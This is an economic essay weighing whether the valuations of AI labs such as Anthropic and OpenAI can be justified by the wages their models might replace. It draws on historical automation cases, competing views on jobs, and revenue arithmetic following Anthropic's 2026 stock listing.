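Weaving turned out differently from farming. The economist James Bessen has calculated that during the nineteenth century machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Each weaver could produce about fifty times as much, yet the number of factory weavers in America went up. Cloth had been so expensive that most people owned very few clothes, and when it became cheap they bought enough to keep more weavers busy. Later, once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further improvements in the machinery eliminated jobs, as they had on farms.

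Farmers and weavers both stayed in the loop, so the difference in jobs came from how much more customers bought when the product became cheaper. Levels assumes that demand for software is like demand for food, but it could be like demand for cloth in 1850. There may be many programs that nobody has written because programmers cost too much. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument about office work. He invoked the Jevons paradox, a nineteenth-century observation that people may use more of something when it becomes more efficient to use. If he is right, AI could increase the demand for people who work with it.

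Automation took telephone operators out of the loop for many local calls. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network, which let callers there dial local numbers themselves. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that young women who reached working age after the switches arrived were as likely to have jobs as those before them, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But women who were already operators when the switches arrived were more likely, ten years later, to be in worse-paid work or to have no job.

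Before electronic machines, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. The historian David Alan Grier describes how observatories, almanac offices and armies employed them, and how a relief project in New York put about 450 unemployed people to work on mathematical tables from 1938. Electronic computers eliminated the occupation within a few decades, although several women who had done the calculations by hand became programmers of ENIAC, one of the first such machines. The rest of science became more productive, because scientists still had to decide what to calculate and could now attempt problems that no roomful of people could have finished.

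The human computers also show that a company can overestimate its market by equating it with the wages of the workers it could replace. Jones estimates that a person needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, and that his phone can do 500 billion such multiplications in the same time. At $30 an hour, people would charge about $250 billion for the same work. Nobody would pay that much, because most of those multiplications are worth doing only if they cost almost nothing, as they do on a phone. The wages of the people who might have done them are therefore a poor guide to what a seller can charge.

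### Speed, breadth and somewhere to go

Farm machinery spread slowly. *What steam power and generative AI have in common* points out that American farms still had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920, two centuries after the first working steam engine. Even the petrol tractor, which went on sale in 1902, had reached only 23 per cent of farms by 1940. An investor who wanted a return of 10 per cent a year would have paid less than 3 cents in 1902 for a dollar of profit in 1940. If AI spread at that pace, it could eventually replace most workers and still be a poor investment at today's prices.

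Deming and colleagues wrote in 2024 that any disruption from AI would also unfold over many decades. Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 suggests that adoption, at least, is happening faster than that. There are also signs of faster job losses. In February the payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools meant it needed fewer people. Farming's share of employment fell by about a fifth every decade, and at that rate a cut of this size would have taken more than twenty years. Block is only one company, and companies sometimes have other reasons for layoffs that they don't disclose. But if faster adoption becomes common, it will help the labs justify their valuations and give workers less time to adjust. Amodei warns that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which Fortune takes to mean that new work may come too late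 for the people who lose their jobs first.

AI also affects more kinds of work at once. The tractor changed farming but left most factory and office work alone, so farmhands who moved to Chicago for factory jobs didn't have to compete with it there. Ojha writes in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* that AI "targets general cognition", so an accountant who retrains as a paralegal may find the same AI model doing both kinds of work.

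Some people therefore think that workers should compare themselves with the horses, not the farmers. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from nearly 27 million in 1918 to about 3 million in 1960, and most of those that remain are kept for pleasure. Albrecht, in *You are not a horse*, objects that this comparison assumes what it needs to prove. If AI becomes a perfect substitute for people, a cheaper AI will of course replace them, but the hard question is how close a substitute it is and what would make it closer. Horses mainly supplied pulling power, and farmers had little other use for them once an engine did that more cheaply, whereas people who left the fields could learn to weld, type or teach.

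Jones expects enough such work to remain for a long time, because full automation would require machines that excel at every mental and physical task, and customers who want to be served by robots. But displaced workers may not want the remaining work or know how to do it. By Deming and colleagues' count, professional jobs, including those of managers, engineers, lawyers, teachers and doctors, grew from less than 10 per cent of American employment in 1880 to about 45 per cent in 2024. That growth provided work for the descendants of farm workers, but AI labs now hope to automate many of the jobs it created.

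## Two other replies: AI can pay without replacing anyone, or people will leave the loop

People who compare AI with farming accept that the labs need to replace workers, but argue that this can happen while a few people stay in the loop. Two other groups reject different premises of the sceptics' argument. The first expects the labs to earn enough by making workers more productive, without having to replace them. The second thinks AI will stop needing people in the loop. Neither group proves that today's valuations are right, but if either is correct, the sceptics' conclusion doesn't follow.

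### More revenue from the same staff

The programmer Kent Beck heard a pitch on a venture capital podcast that a firm could replace $1 million in salaries with a $100,000 AI service. In *The Pinhole View of AI Value*, he agrees that firms can save money this way, but points out that a company also becomes more valuable if it sells more, makes the same sales sooner or delays costs.

Beck imagines a support team of ten that can handle as many inquiries as 25 people used to. The firm takes on more customers instead of shrinking the team. It could also use AI translation to try selling in a new country before it hires a team there. Beck thinks this option is worth something even if the firm never uses it.

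The value of speed depends on the case. In one of Beck's examples, a sale closes in 60 days instead of 90. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, getting the money a month sooner raises its value by less than 1 per cent. But suppose a drug earns $1 billion a year until its patent expires on a fixed date. If AI gets the drug to market a year earlier, the company gains an extra year of sales and could pay an AI lab well without dismissing any scientists. Such gains are limited because AI speeds up only part of the work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) points out that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

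Some of Beck's examples are closer to replacement than he suggests. In one, a team handles growth that would normally require two new employees, so the firm hires them six months later. Nobody loses a job, but the firm saves six months of wages that two people would have earned. The support team's new customers may also have left a rival, which would then need fewer staff.

### AI as normal technology

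Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest version of the view that AI will mostly help workers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, with people in control. Controlling AI would become a growing part of people's work.

They expect reorganising work to be the slowest step. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. The large gains came after they rearranged their factories around the assembly line, which Narayanan says took 40 years.

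Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) use software as their main test because programmers adopted AI so quickly. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. AI has taken over much of the building, but Narayanan thinks that was only about a third of the work. If that third took no time at all, a team could produce at most 50 per cent more. This fits fairly well with a study they cite of 100,000 developers, in which AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent.

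Better models could presumably make some of the decisions too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it just as cheaply, so firms compete on harder decisions that still need people. They also argue that demand for software, unlike demand for food, is nowhere near a ceiling, which sets programmers apart from the farmers Levels compared them with. The amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code.

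They consider Block's layoffs weak evidence that AI is replacing workers, although the company attributed the cuts to AI. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist who quit said she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21 per cent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per cent had made them because of AI they were already using.

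Even so, the job figures are less comforting than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They cite research by Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of American software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Employers can replace a lot of labour just by hiring less, and if that gap lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer of these jobs than without AI.

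Some heads of AI labs now sound more like Narayanan and Kapoor. Newport reports in *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Amodei now talks about AI replacing large parts of jobs instead of whole jobs. Replacing large parts of many jobs could still eliminate many hours of human work.

Revenue is better evidence for this view than the lab chiefs' statements. Imas told Patel in June 2026 that "you really have to squint" to see any effect of AI in American employment data. By the end of July, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. Unless job losses are hidden in slower hiring, most of that money probably came from customers who had kept their staff.

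Workers who keep their jobs may still lose pay. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, imagine two AI tools for aircraft mechanics, whose median pay in the United States is $79,000. One suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, who can then take on harder problems. The other gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the work. Both tools need a person, but with the second, airlines have no reason to keep paying for training and experience, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them.

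### Customers who want a person

Some work may stay with people because customers prefer to have a person do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas calls this work the relational sector and expects it to grow as AI makes other things cheap. Cheaper goods leave people with more to spend, and richer households already spend a larger share of their budgets on things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also includes nursing, therapy and childcare, and says these kinds of work together employ nearly 50 million Americans.

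Imas has some evidence from an experiment in which he and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44 per cent more if it was the only copy instead of one of many, but a print made with AI only 21 per cent more. Imas thinks that people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

His example from business is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said customers were staying longer partly because of handwritten notes on cups. He also mentioned ceramic cups and better seats, so the seating may explain part of the change.

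Trammell doubts that a taste for human service will keep labour's share of income high. He suggests that an economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that once people had all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers is still close to zero. Trammell expects AI to speed up this kind of invention. Imas claims only that the labour share won't fall to zero, not that it will stay high.

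Imas's argument favors workers more than the labs. If patients insist on a human nurse, no lab can collect the nurse's wages, however good its models are, though it can still sell the hospital software to handle paperwork.

### What help is worth

Employers may pay far less for AI that helps workers than for AI that replaces them. If an employee costs $100,000 a year and earns her firm about that much, a tool that makes her 20 per cent more productive is worth at most $20,000 a year, while a machine that does her whole job is worth up to $100,000. Acemoglu and colleagues want more AI that supports workers, but they concede that leading firms expect to make more money by automating expertise.

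The difference shrinks as the tool improves. If it doubled the employee's output and her firm could sell all of it, the tool would be worth as much as a second employee. A tool that helps a worker is also easier to provide than one that replaces her. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an automatic system has to be almost flawless, whereas a stethoscope is useful to a doctor without being infallible.

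Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability, which includes getting the same task right every time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. A lab's AI may therefore be able to help with many kinds of work that it can't yet take over. Making all the world's workers 10 per cent more productive would be worth about a tenth of their pay, or $6 trillion a year. The $1.2 trillion that Damodaran thinks Anthropic needs is a fifth of that.

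Unger and Narayanan say in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026) that a small but growing minority of businesses now prefer AI that works with their staff, after attempts at full automation disappointed them.

A more serious difficulty is how long the profits may take to arrive. If AI takes as long to become profitable as electricity did in factories, an investor who wants 10 per cent a year should pay only about 2 cents today for each dollar of eventual profit. The labs could therefore be overpriced, as the sceptics say, even if Narayanan is right that AI will make workers vastly more productive. Anthropic's growth suggests that customers will pay a lot before they have finished reorganising, but its valuation depends on them soon paying many times more.

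### Automating everything

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize to help automate the entire economy. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI models can practise long tasks, coordinate with others and deal with interruptions. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (2025), they describe their potential market as "absurdly large", because workers earn around $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. They acknowledged that the models of the time were unreliable and couldn't carry out long plans. Patel is one of their investors, so he stands to profit from full automation even though he doubts that it is close.

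Patel and Trammell explain, in the interview with Imas, why people might leave the loop even where they could still be useful. At present, one bad step can ruin a product, so firms keep people on the steps that AI does unreliably. Once AI does most of the work faster and better, the steps done by people may become the weak ones. A firm whose AI systems worked thousands of times faster than people would lose a lot of time whenever a system had to wait for a person's approval.

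Narayanan and Kapoor reply that societies can keep people accountable through law and policy, however capable AI becomes. Trammell thinks such rules will be temporary, because if political systems run by AI are much more efficient, they will eventually outcompete the others. This disagreement is mostly about politics, so better AI models won't settle it.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel consider how full automation would affect incomes. Until now, machines have needed workers. A third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, so as the owners of capital accumulate more hammers, they earn less on each one and the workers who use them earn more. Robots that could do every job wouldn't need workers, so extra robots would stay useful however many there were, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100 per cent.

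In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil accept that wages would collapse, perhaps to less than people need to survive. Employers wouldn't pay a person more than it cost to have AI do the same work. In Restrepo's formal model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), wages settle at the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. But Barnett and colleagues think most people would be much better off, because they would live on investments and government payments. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. They calculate that if the economy grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000 a year on average.

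Qatar is an awkward example because most people who work there aren't eligible for most of those benefits. Many Americans would also depend entirely on the government's generosity. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. They think only a steep worldwide tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that their essay mixes up many separate questions, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

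How much full automation is worth to investors today depends on when it arrives. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, cites a survey in which AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was soon after 2100. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, a dollar of profit in 2100 is worth less than a tenth of a cent today. The survey came out before the advances of 2026, and partial automation could be profitable much sooner. But full automation does little to justify current valuations unless it arrives within a couple of decades.

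### If machine labour becomes cheap

Investors in the labs could be right about full automation and still be disappointed. The $60 trillion that Mechanize counts is what people charge for their work, and AI that could do all of it would bring the price down. Suppose an hour of work costs $30 from a person and $1 in computing from an AI. If competition between labs pushed the price close to $1, the work people now do for $60 trillion would cost about $2 trillion, and most of that would pay for chips and electricity. Wages would collapse, but the labs would not become very profitable. Nearly all income would still go to owners of capital, but these include the owners of land, power stations and robots as well as the labs' shareholders.

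The labs could also do badly if AI became plentiful while people were still necessary. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. The owners earn a lot while water is scarce, but if they keep digging new oases until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their combined income falls too. Similarly, if AI made people enormously productive but some important work still needed them, AI's share of spending would eventually level off or fall, and labour's share could even rise. Trammell and Patel expect full automation in the end, but this part of their argument supports the sceptics.

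Optimists answer that demand may grow fast enough to keep prices up. Patel notes that renting an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, costs more than it did three years ago, even though much better chips are now available, because smarter models have made computing more valuable. Barnett and colleagues expect trillions of AI workers, so the labs might make up for low prices by selling enormous amounts of work. But at $1 an hour, customers would have to buy thirty times the amount of work that people now do to spend $60 trillion. And if a shortage of computing keeps prices high, much of the money will go to the chips' owners.

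### What each view predicts

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil sorts people in the debate over AI and jobs by how soon they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how strongly they expect new jobs to appear. Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu are among "the patient", and Amodei and Altman among "the alarmed". Neither criterion covers what the labs will earn, so people who agree about jobs can still disagree about valuations. Few of these people have made forecasts for all four outcomes in the table, and some of the entries are only what their arguments imply.

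| View | Jobs | Wages | Labour share | Labs' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs people, so the labs are overpriced | Most remain, with fewer openings for beginners | Rise for people with good judgement | Changes little | Similar to other software, and too low for the prices |
| AI will need few people, as farming does | Fall steeply in the affected work | Rise overall, but may lag for years in the affected work | Depends on where displaced workers go | A small part of the value of the labour saved |
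| AI pays by helping people | Stable or growing overall | Rise where AI extends people's skills, fall where it makes them unnecessary | Mostly holds up, though Imas thinks it may fall | Potentially large, but perhaps decades away |
| People leave the loop | Few, mainly where customers want a person | Collapse, perhaps below subsistence | Falls towards zero | Enormous if AI labour stays expensive, disappointing if it becomes cheap |

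## How much revenue the prices require, and who would keep it

Sceptics start from the claim that the labs' current valuations make sense only if their revenue grows to equal a large share of what the world pays in wages. This became easier to test in November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the stock market, because the listing gave it a public share price and required it to publish its accounts.

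### What investors pay and what the labs earn

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The valuation was well below the $2 trillion rumoured earlier, but the share price was above the $70 to $78 range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before. On the first day of trading, the company was worth $2.01 trillion at the opening and about $1.75 trillion at the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below $83 within days, then climbed to $121.50 on 3 December, when ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's value at almost $2.2 trillion.

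Other reports from the same day give a much lower value. 第一财经's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) gives $1.57 trillion, at nearly the same share price. Dividing each value by its share price gives about 18 billion shares for ABC Bourse and 13 billion for 第一财经. ABC Bourse's figure includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue in future. 第一财经 doesn't say which shares it counts, but presumably leaves those out. The higher figure is more useful here because today's shareholders will have to split future profits with the owners of any new shares.

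Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion. At the third-quarter rate, yearly revenue would be $68 billion, and investors are paying about 32 times that.

Reports also give several figures for what Anthropic has promised to spend on computing. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October filing, and says Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70 per cent) of that. The amended filing a week later gave a total of $895.4 billion for all purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September. Nearly all of these are for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96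 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments.

Rijo describes the $895.4 billion in commitments as spread over the next two decades, which averages about $45 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic was already spending on computing at a rate of roughly $39 billion a year. The commitments would be ruinous if revenue collapsed, but paying for them doesn't require the trillions of dollars a year that Anthropic needs to justify its share price.

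OpenAI isn't listed, so its valuation depends on what private investors will pay. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off a listing until 2027. That valuation is closer to an asking price than a market price. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

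| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $2.2 trillion, from the share price on 3 December | $1.25 trillion, sought from private investors |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Valuation divided by four times quarterly revenue | 32 | 31 |

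OpenAI told investors that its loss was $10.9 billion, but 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) notes that this leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. The table includes that pay in OpenAI's loss because Anthropic's loss also includes pay in shares.

OpenAI also publishes an annualised revenue figure, which partly depends on forecasts of how much customers will use its products. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this figure was about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

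The two companies' revenues are not quite comparable either. Many customers buy AI models through cloud platforms run by companies such as Amazon. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the platform passes on $80. You and Bye (2026) explain in *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic would count the whole $100 as revenue, while OpenAI would count only the $80 it receives. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through such platforms, so its lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks.

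### From a price to a revenue target

In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran thinks Anthropic would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion a year to justify the $2 trillion price rumoured in August if the market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion a year if it takes fifteen. He assumes in both cases that investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and that Anthropic will eventually keep 30 per cent of its revenue as profit after tax.

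He doesn't show the working, but it is possible to reconstruct it:

1. An investor who wants 10 per cent a year needs $2 trillion to grow to $5.2 trillion in ten years, because 2 × 1.1¹⁰ = 5.2.
2. Revenue of $1.2 trillion at a margin of 30 per cent gives a yearly profit of $360 billion.
3. For a company with that profit to be worth $5.2 trillion, investors must be willing to pay about 14 times its yearly profit.

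The fifteen-year version gives almost the same multiple. The investor needs $8.4 trillion, which is 14 times the $600 billion Anthropic would earn on revenue of $2 trillion.

The general formula is:

break-even revenue = price today × (1 + required return)^years ÷ (profit margin × multiple of profit)

A multiple of 14 is reasonable for a mature company. An investor who wants a return of 10 per cent a year would pay that much for a company that could pay out all its profits and whose profits grow by 3 per cent a year for ever. If investors were still excited enough about Anthropic in 2036 to pay 25 times its profit, revenue of about $760 billion would justify its current price.

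The table keeps the multiple that Damodaran's figures imply and varies the price and the margin. He assumes a 20 per cent margin for the AI industry as a whole.

| Price | Profit margin after tax | Revenue needed if the market matures in 10 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion (November offering) | 30% | $0.9 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $2 trillion (Damodaran) | 30% | $1.2 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
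| $2.2 trillion (3 December) | 30% | $1.3 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| $2.2 trillion | 20% | $2.0 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| $2.2 trillion | 15% | $2.6 trillion | $4.4 trillion |

The margin matters more than the recent ups and downs of the share price. If competition halves the margin, Anthropic needs twice the revenue.

To reach $1.3 trillion in yearly revenue in ten years, Anthropic would have to grow by about 35 per cent a year. That is slower than its recent growth, but very few companies have sustained that rate from such a large base. The world's largest firms have yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions, according to You and Bye, so Anthropic would need more revenue than any of them. If it met its reported goal of almost $200 billion in sales by the end of the decade, it would be slightly behind the required pace.

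Issuing more shares would raise the target. The calculation assumes that Anthropic won't do this, but AI labs pay their staff partly in shares and often sell shares to raise money. The target is also an average over possible futures, so if investors see an even chance that Anthropic ends up worth nothing, it would have to earn about $2.6 trillion a year in the futures where it succeeds. Inflation makes the target easier to reach. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, $1.3 trillion in 2036 will buy what about $1.1 trillion buys today.

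The share price may also reflect things that have little to do with revenue in 2036. It rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to 1 December. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) attributes this to Anthropic's inclusion in a stock-market index and to news that its models might have broken some encryption. By 3 December, the revenue needed to justify the price had risen from about $0.9 trillion to $1.3 trillion in little more than a week. Some funds have to buy whatever is in an index, whatever their managers think about AI. The bank JPMorgan expects such funds and others to buy $12.7 billion of Anthropic's shares if the company joins the Nasdaq 100, according to ABC Bourse. Investors bought only about 6 per cent of Anthropic's shares in the public offering, so purchases on that scale could move the price.

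### A few per cent of the world's wages

Revenue of $1.3 trillion is between 4 and 5 per cent of the $30 trillion market that Anthropic reportedly planned to show investors, and about 2 per cent of what the world's workers earn. In the hardest case in the table, with a low margin and a fifteen-year wait, Anthropic would need revenue equal to 6 or 7 per cent of what workers earn today, and their pay will probably have risen a good deal by then. So the sceptics' claim about wages is still too strong when applied to Anthropic alone, even at the higher share price.

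The claim is closer to the truth for the industry as a whole. Damodaran adds up the prices of AI companies, including the AI businesses inside larger firms, and gets about $5 trillion, which he thinks is probably too low. To justify that price with a margin of 20 per cent, the companies would together need revenue of $5 trillion a year in ten years' time, or more than $8 trillion a year if it takes fifteen years. The ten-year revenue is 7 or 8 per cent of what the world's workers earn, and the fifteen-year revenue is 11 to 13 per cent.

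Five trillion dollars is also more than three times what businesses outside China spend on enterprise software. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts revenue from all generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) at almost $200 billion a year, so the industry would have to grow about 25-fold. Prices have risen since August. Anthropic and OpenAI now account for almost $3.5 trillion, leaving $1.5 trillion of Damodaran's total for everyone else, including Google.

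The sceptics have a better case against the combined price of AI companies than against any one company's price, because one price can be right even if the total is too high. Anthropic could get its $1.3 trillion by winning about a quarter of a $5 trillion market or two-thirds of a $2 trillion market. In the smaller market, Anthropic's shareholders would do well, but most investors in its rivals would lose money.

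### How many wages the labs would have to save

No employer will pay a lab the whole of what it saves on wages, so the labs have to save their customers much more than they earn:

wages saved = revenue from replacing labour ÷ share of the saving that the lab is paid

The saving here is what is left after the employer pays people to check the AI's work. The next table assumes that the labs get all their revenue this way. The percentages are the wages saved as a share of total pay of $60 trillion.

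| Yearly revenue | If labs get 10% of the saving | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic now: $68 billion | $0.7 trillion (1%) | $0.3 trillion (0.6%) | $0.1 trillion (0.2%) |
| Anthropic's target: $1.3 trillion | $13 trillion (22%) | $6.6 trillion (11%) | $2.6 trillion (4%) |
| The industry's target: $5 trillion | $50 trillion (83%) | $25 trillion (42%) | $10 trillion (17%) |

The amount of work AI would have to replace depends on what share of the saved wages the lab gets. In the venture capitalists' pitch that Kent Beck heard, a $100,000 AI service replaced $1 million in salaries, so the service cost 10 per cent of the wages it replaced. If every lab charged that little, the industry could justify its valuations from wages alone only by eliminating five-sixths of the world's paid work. At 50 per cent, it would have to eliminate about a sixth, which is still a large change but could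 leave many people in the loop.

A low price makes replacing workers more attractive to customers, but the lab's AI must then replace more workers to justify the lab's valuation. Investors who hope AI will be both very cheap and very profitable are therefore counting on either enormous job losses or a lot of revenue from other sources.

Some of the revenue could come from budgets that already exist. A tenth of enterprise software spending outside China would give Anthropic $150 billion, and 250 million subscribers paying $20 a month would add $60 billion. Together these would cover about a sixth of its target. OpenAI also sells advertising, but in August that business was on course to bring in only $1 billion a year.

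This leaves about $1.1 trillion, which Anthropic could earn by helping customers produce more. Suppose that half of it comes from saved wages and half from extra output, and that Anthropic gets a fifth of the benefit in both cases. Its AI would have to save employers $2.8 trillion in wages, nearly 5 per cent of the world total, and add another $2.8 trillion to world output, an increase of a little over 2 per cent. If the whole $1.1 trillion came from extra output, nobody would have to lose a job, but Anthropic's AI would have to raise world output by almost 5 per cent.

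A high share price could mean investors expect mass replacement of workers at a low charge, modest replacement at a high charge, or a boom in which most people keep their jobs. The price would be the same in all these cases, so we can infer very little from it about what investors expect to happen to wages.

The industry as a whole has fewer options. If AI companies kept a fifth of the benefit they created, and none of it came from saved wages, they would have to add $25 trillion to world output, about 21 per cent, to earn $5 trillion. That is possible, but people who think AI companies can earn this much without replacing workers would have to believe in a very large boom within ten or fifteen years.

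### Why innovators usually keep so little

A fifth may be an optimistic share of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, because rivals copied the innovations and prices fell.

Nordhaus measured profit, but the shares in the table above are based on revenue. A lab that charges a fifth of the benefit and keeps 30 per cent of its revenue as profit keeps 6 per cent of the benefit, almost three times Nordhaus's average. To match his average, it would have to charge about 7 per cent of the benefit, which is within the range of estimates for tractor makers. At that share, Anthropic's target would require benefits of about $18 trillion a year, or 15 per cent of world output.

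The comparison is rough, because Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on capital and a few companies may have kept far more than the average for the whole economy. An investor in Anthropic is betting that it will be one of those exceptions. But someone who expects AI to be as valuable as electricity still needs a reason to think the labs will keep more of the value than most innovators have.

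One reason Anthropic might not keep its revenue is that customers can leave. Fried reports that many of them pay for what they use, without multi-year commitments. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one of them moved to a rival, Anthropic would lose the income at once but still owe much of the computing cost.

Competition has already started to affect prices, and OpenAI has cut its own aggressively. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion in the same period, so customers have so far increased their use much faster than Anthropic has lowered its prices.

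Cheap models that anybody can download may be a bigger threat than other labs. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. Any company with enough computers can run a downloadable model and sell access to it for little more than the cost of computing. If the gap stays that short, a lab has only a few months to charge a high price for a new ability before customers have a cheap alternative, unless its model is better in ways that benchmarks don't measure.

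Some of a lab's sales may help its competitors catch up. Anthropic says customers who broke its rules provided 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Some experts Fried cites think many of these customers were engaged in distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and using the answers to train another.

Customers may also have reasons to stay. Damodaran thinks that closed models give their makers more power over prices, and that products built around a customer's own data are hard to replace. He expects the market to split into a mass market, where companies sell basic AI and compete on cost, and a premium market, where a lab whose AI can do the work of highly paid people may earn better margins for longer. If he is right, Anthropic's 30 per cent margin depends on staying in the premium market, which is also where replacing workers is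 worth most.

### What the suppliers get

The labs also have to pay the companies that make chips and run data centres. In the third quarter Anthropic took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing, up from 68 cents a year earlier, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). So 58 cents of each dollar of third-quarter revenue went on computing.

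Anthropic's recent computing bill included $5.0 billion in the third quarter for computing rented at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than computing under long contracts. When customers want more AI than the available chips can provide, chip owners can raise their prices and take some of the money that would otherwise have gone to the lab. Anthropic's long contracts are an attempt to avoid this, but it must still pay for the computing if demand is lower than it expects.

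Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, collect fees when customers buy its models through their platforms, and own shares in it, so they would benefit from its success. They also sell their own AI, and they could do well even if a rival lab took Anthropic's customers, because the rival would need computers too.

Suppliers have also helped to pay for Anthropic's growth. Seven of them, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of its shares at the offering price of $83, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). This would cover about eight months of Anthropic's spending on computing at its third-quarter rate, so much of the money may return to the companies that invested it. Anthropic's growth also increases these suppliers' sales, which gives them a reason to buy the shares that an ordinary investor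 doesn't have. Their purchase is therefore weaker evidence than an ordinary investor's would be that the shares are worth the price.

### Margins and growth so far

Anthropic is still a long way from a margin of 30 per cent after tax. At the American corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, it would need to make 38 cents before tax on each dollar of revenue, leaving 62 cents for all its costs. Computing alone took 58 cents in the third quarter. Anthropic's adjusted margin, which leaves out pay in shares and some charitable donations, was 15 per cent before tax, down from 19 per cent in the second quarter. With those costs included, the company made an operating loss of $567 million.

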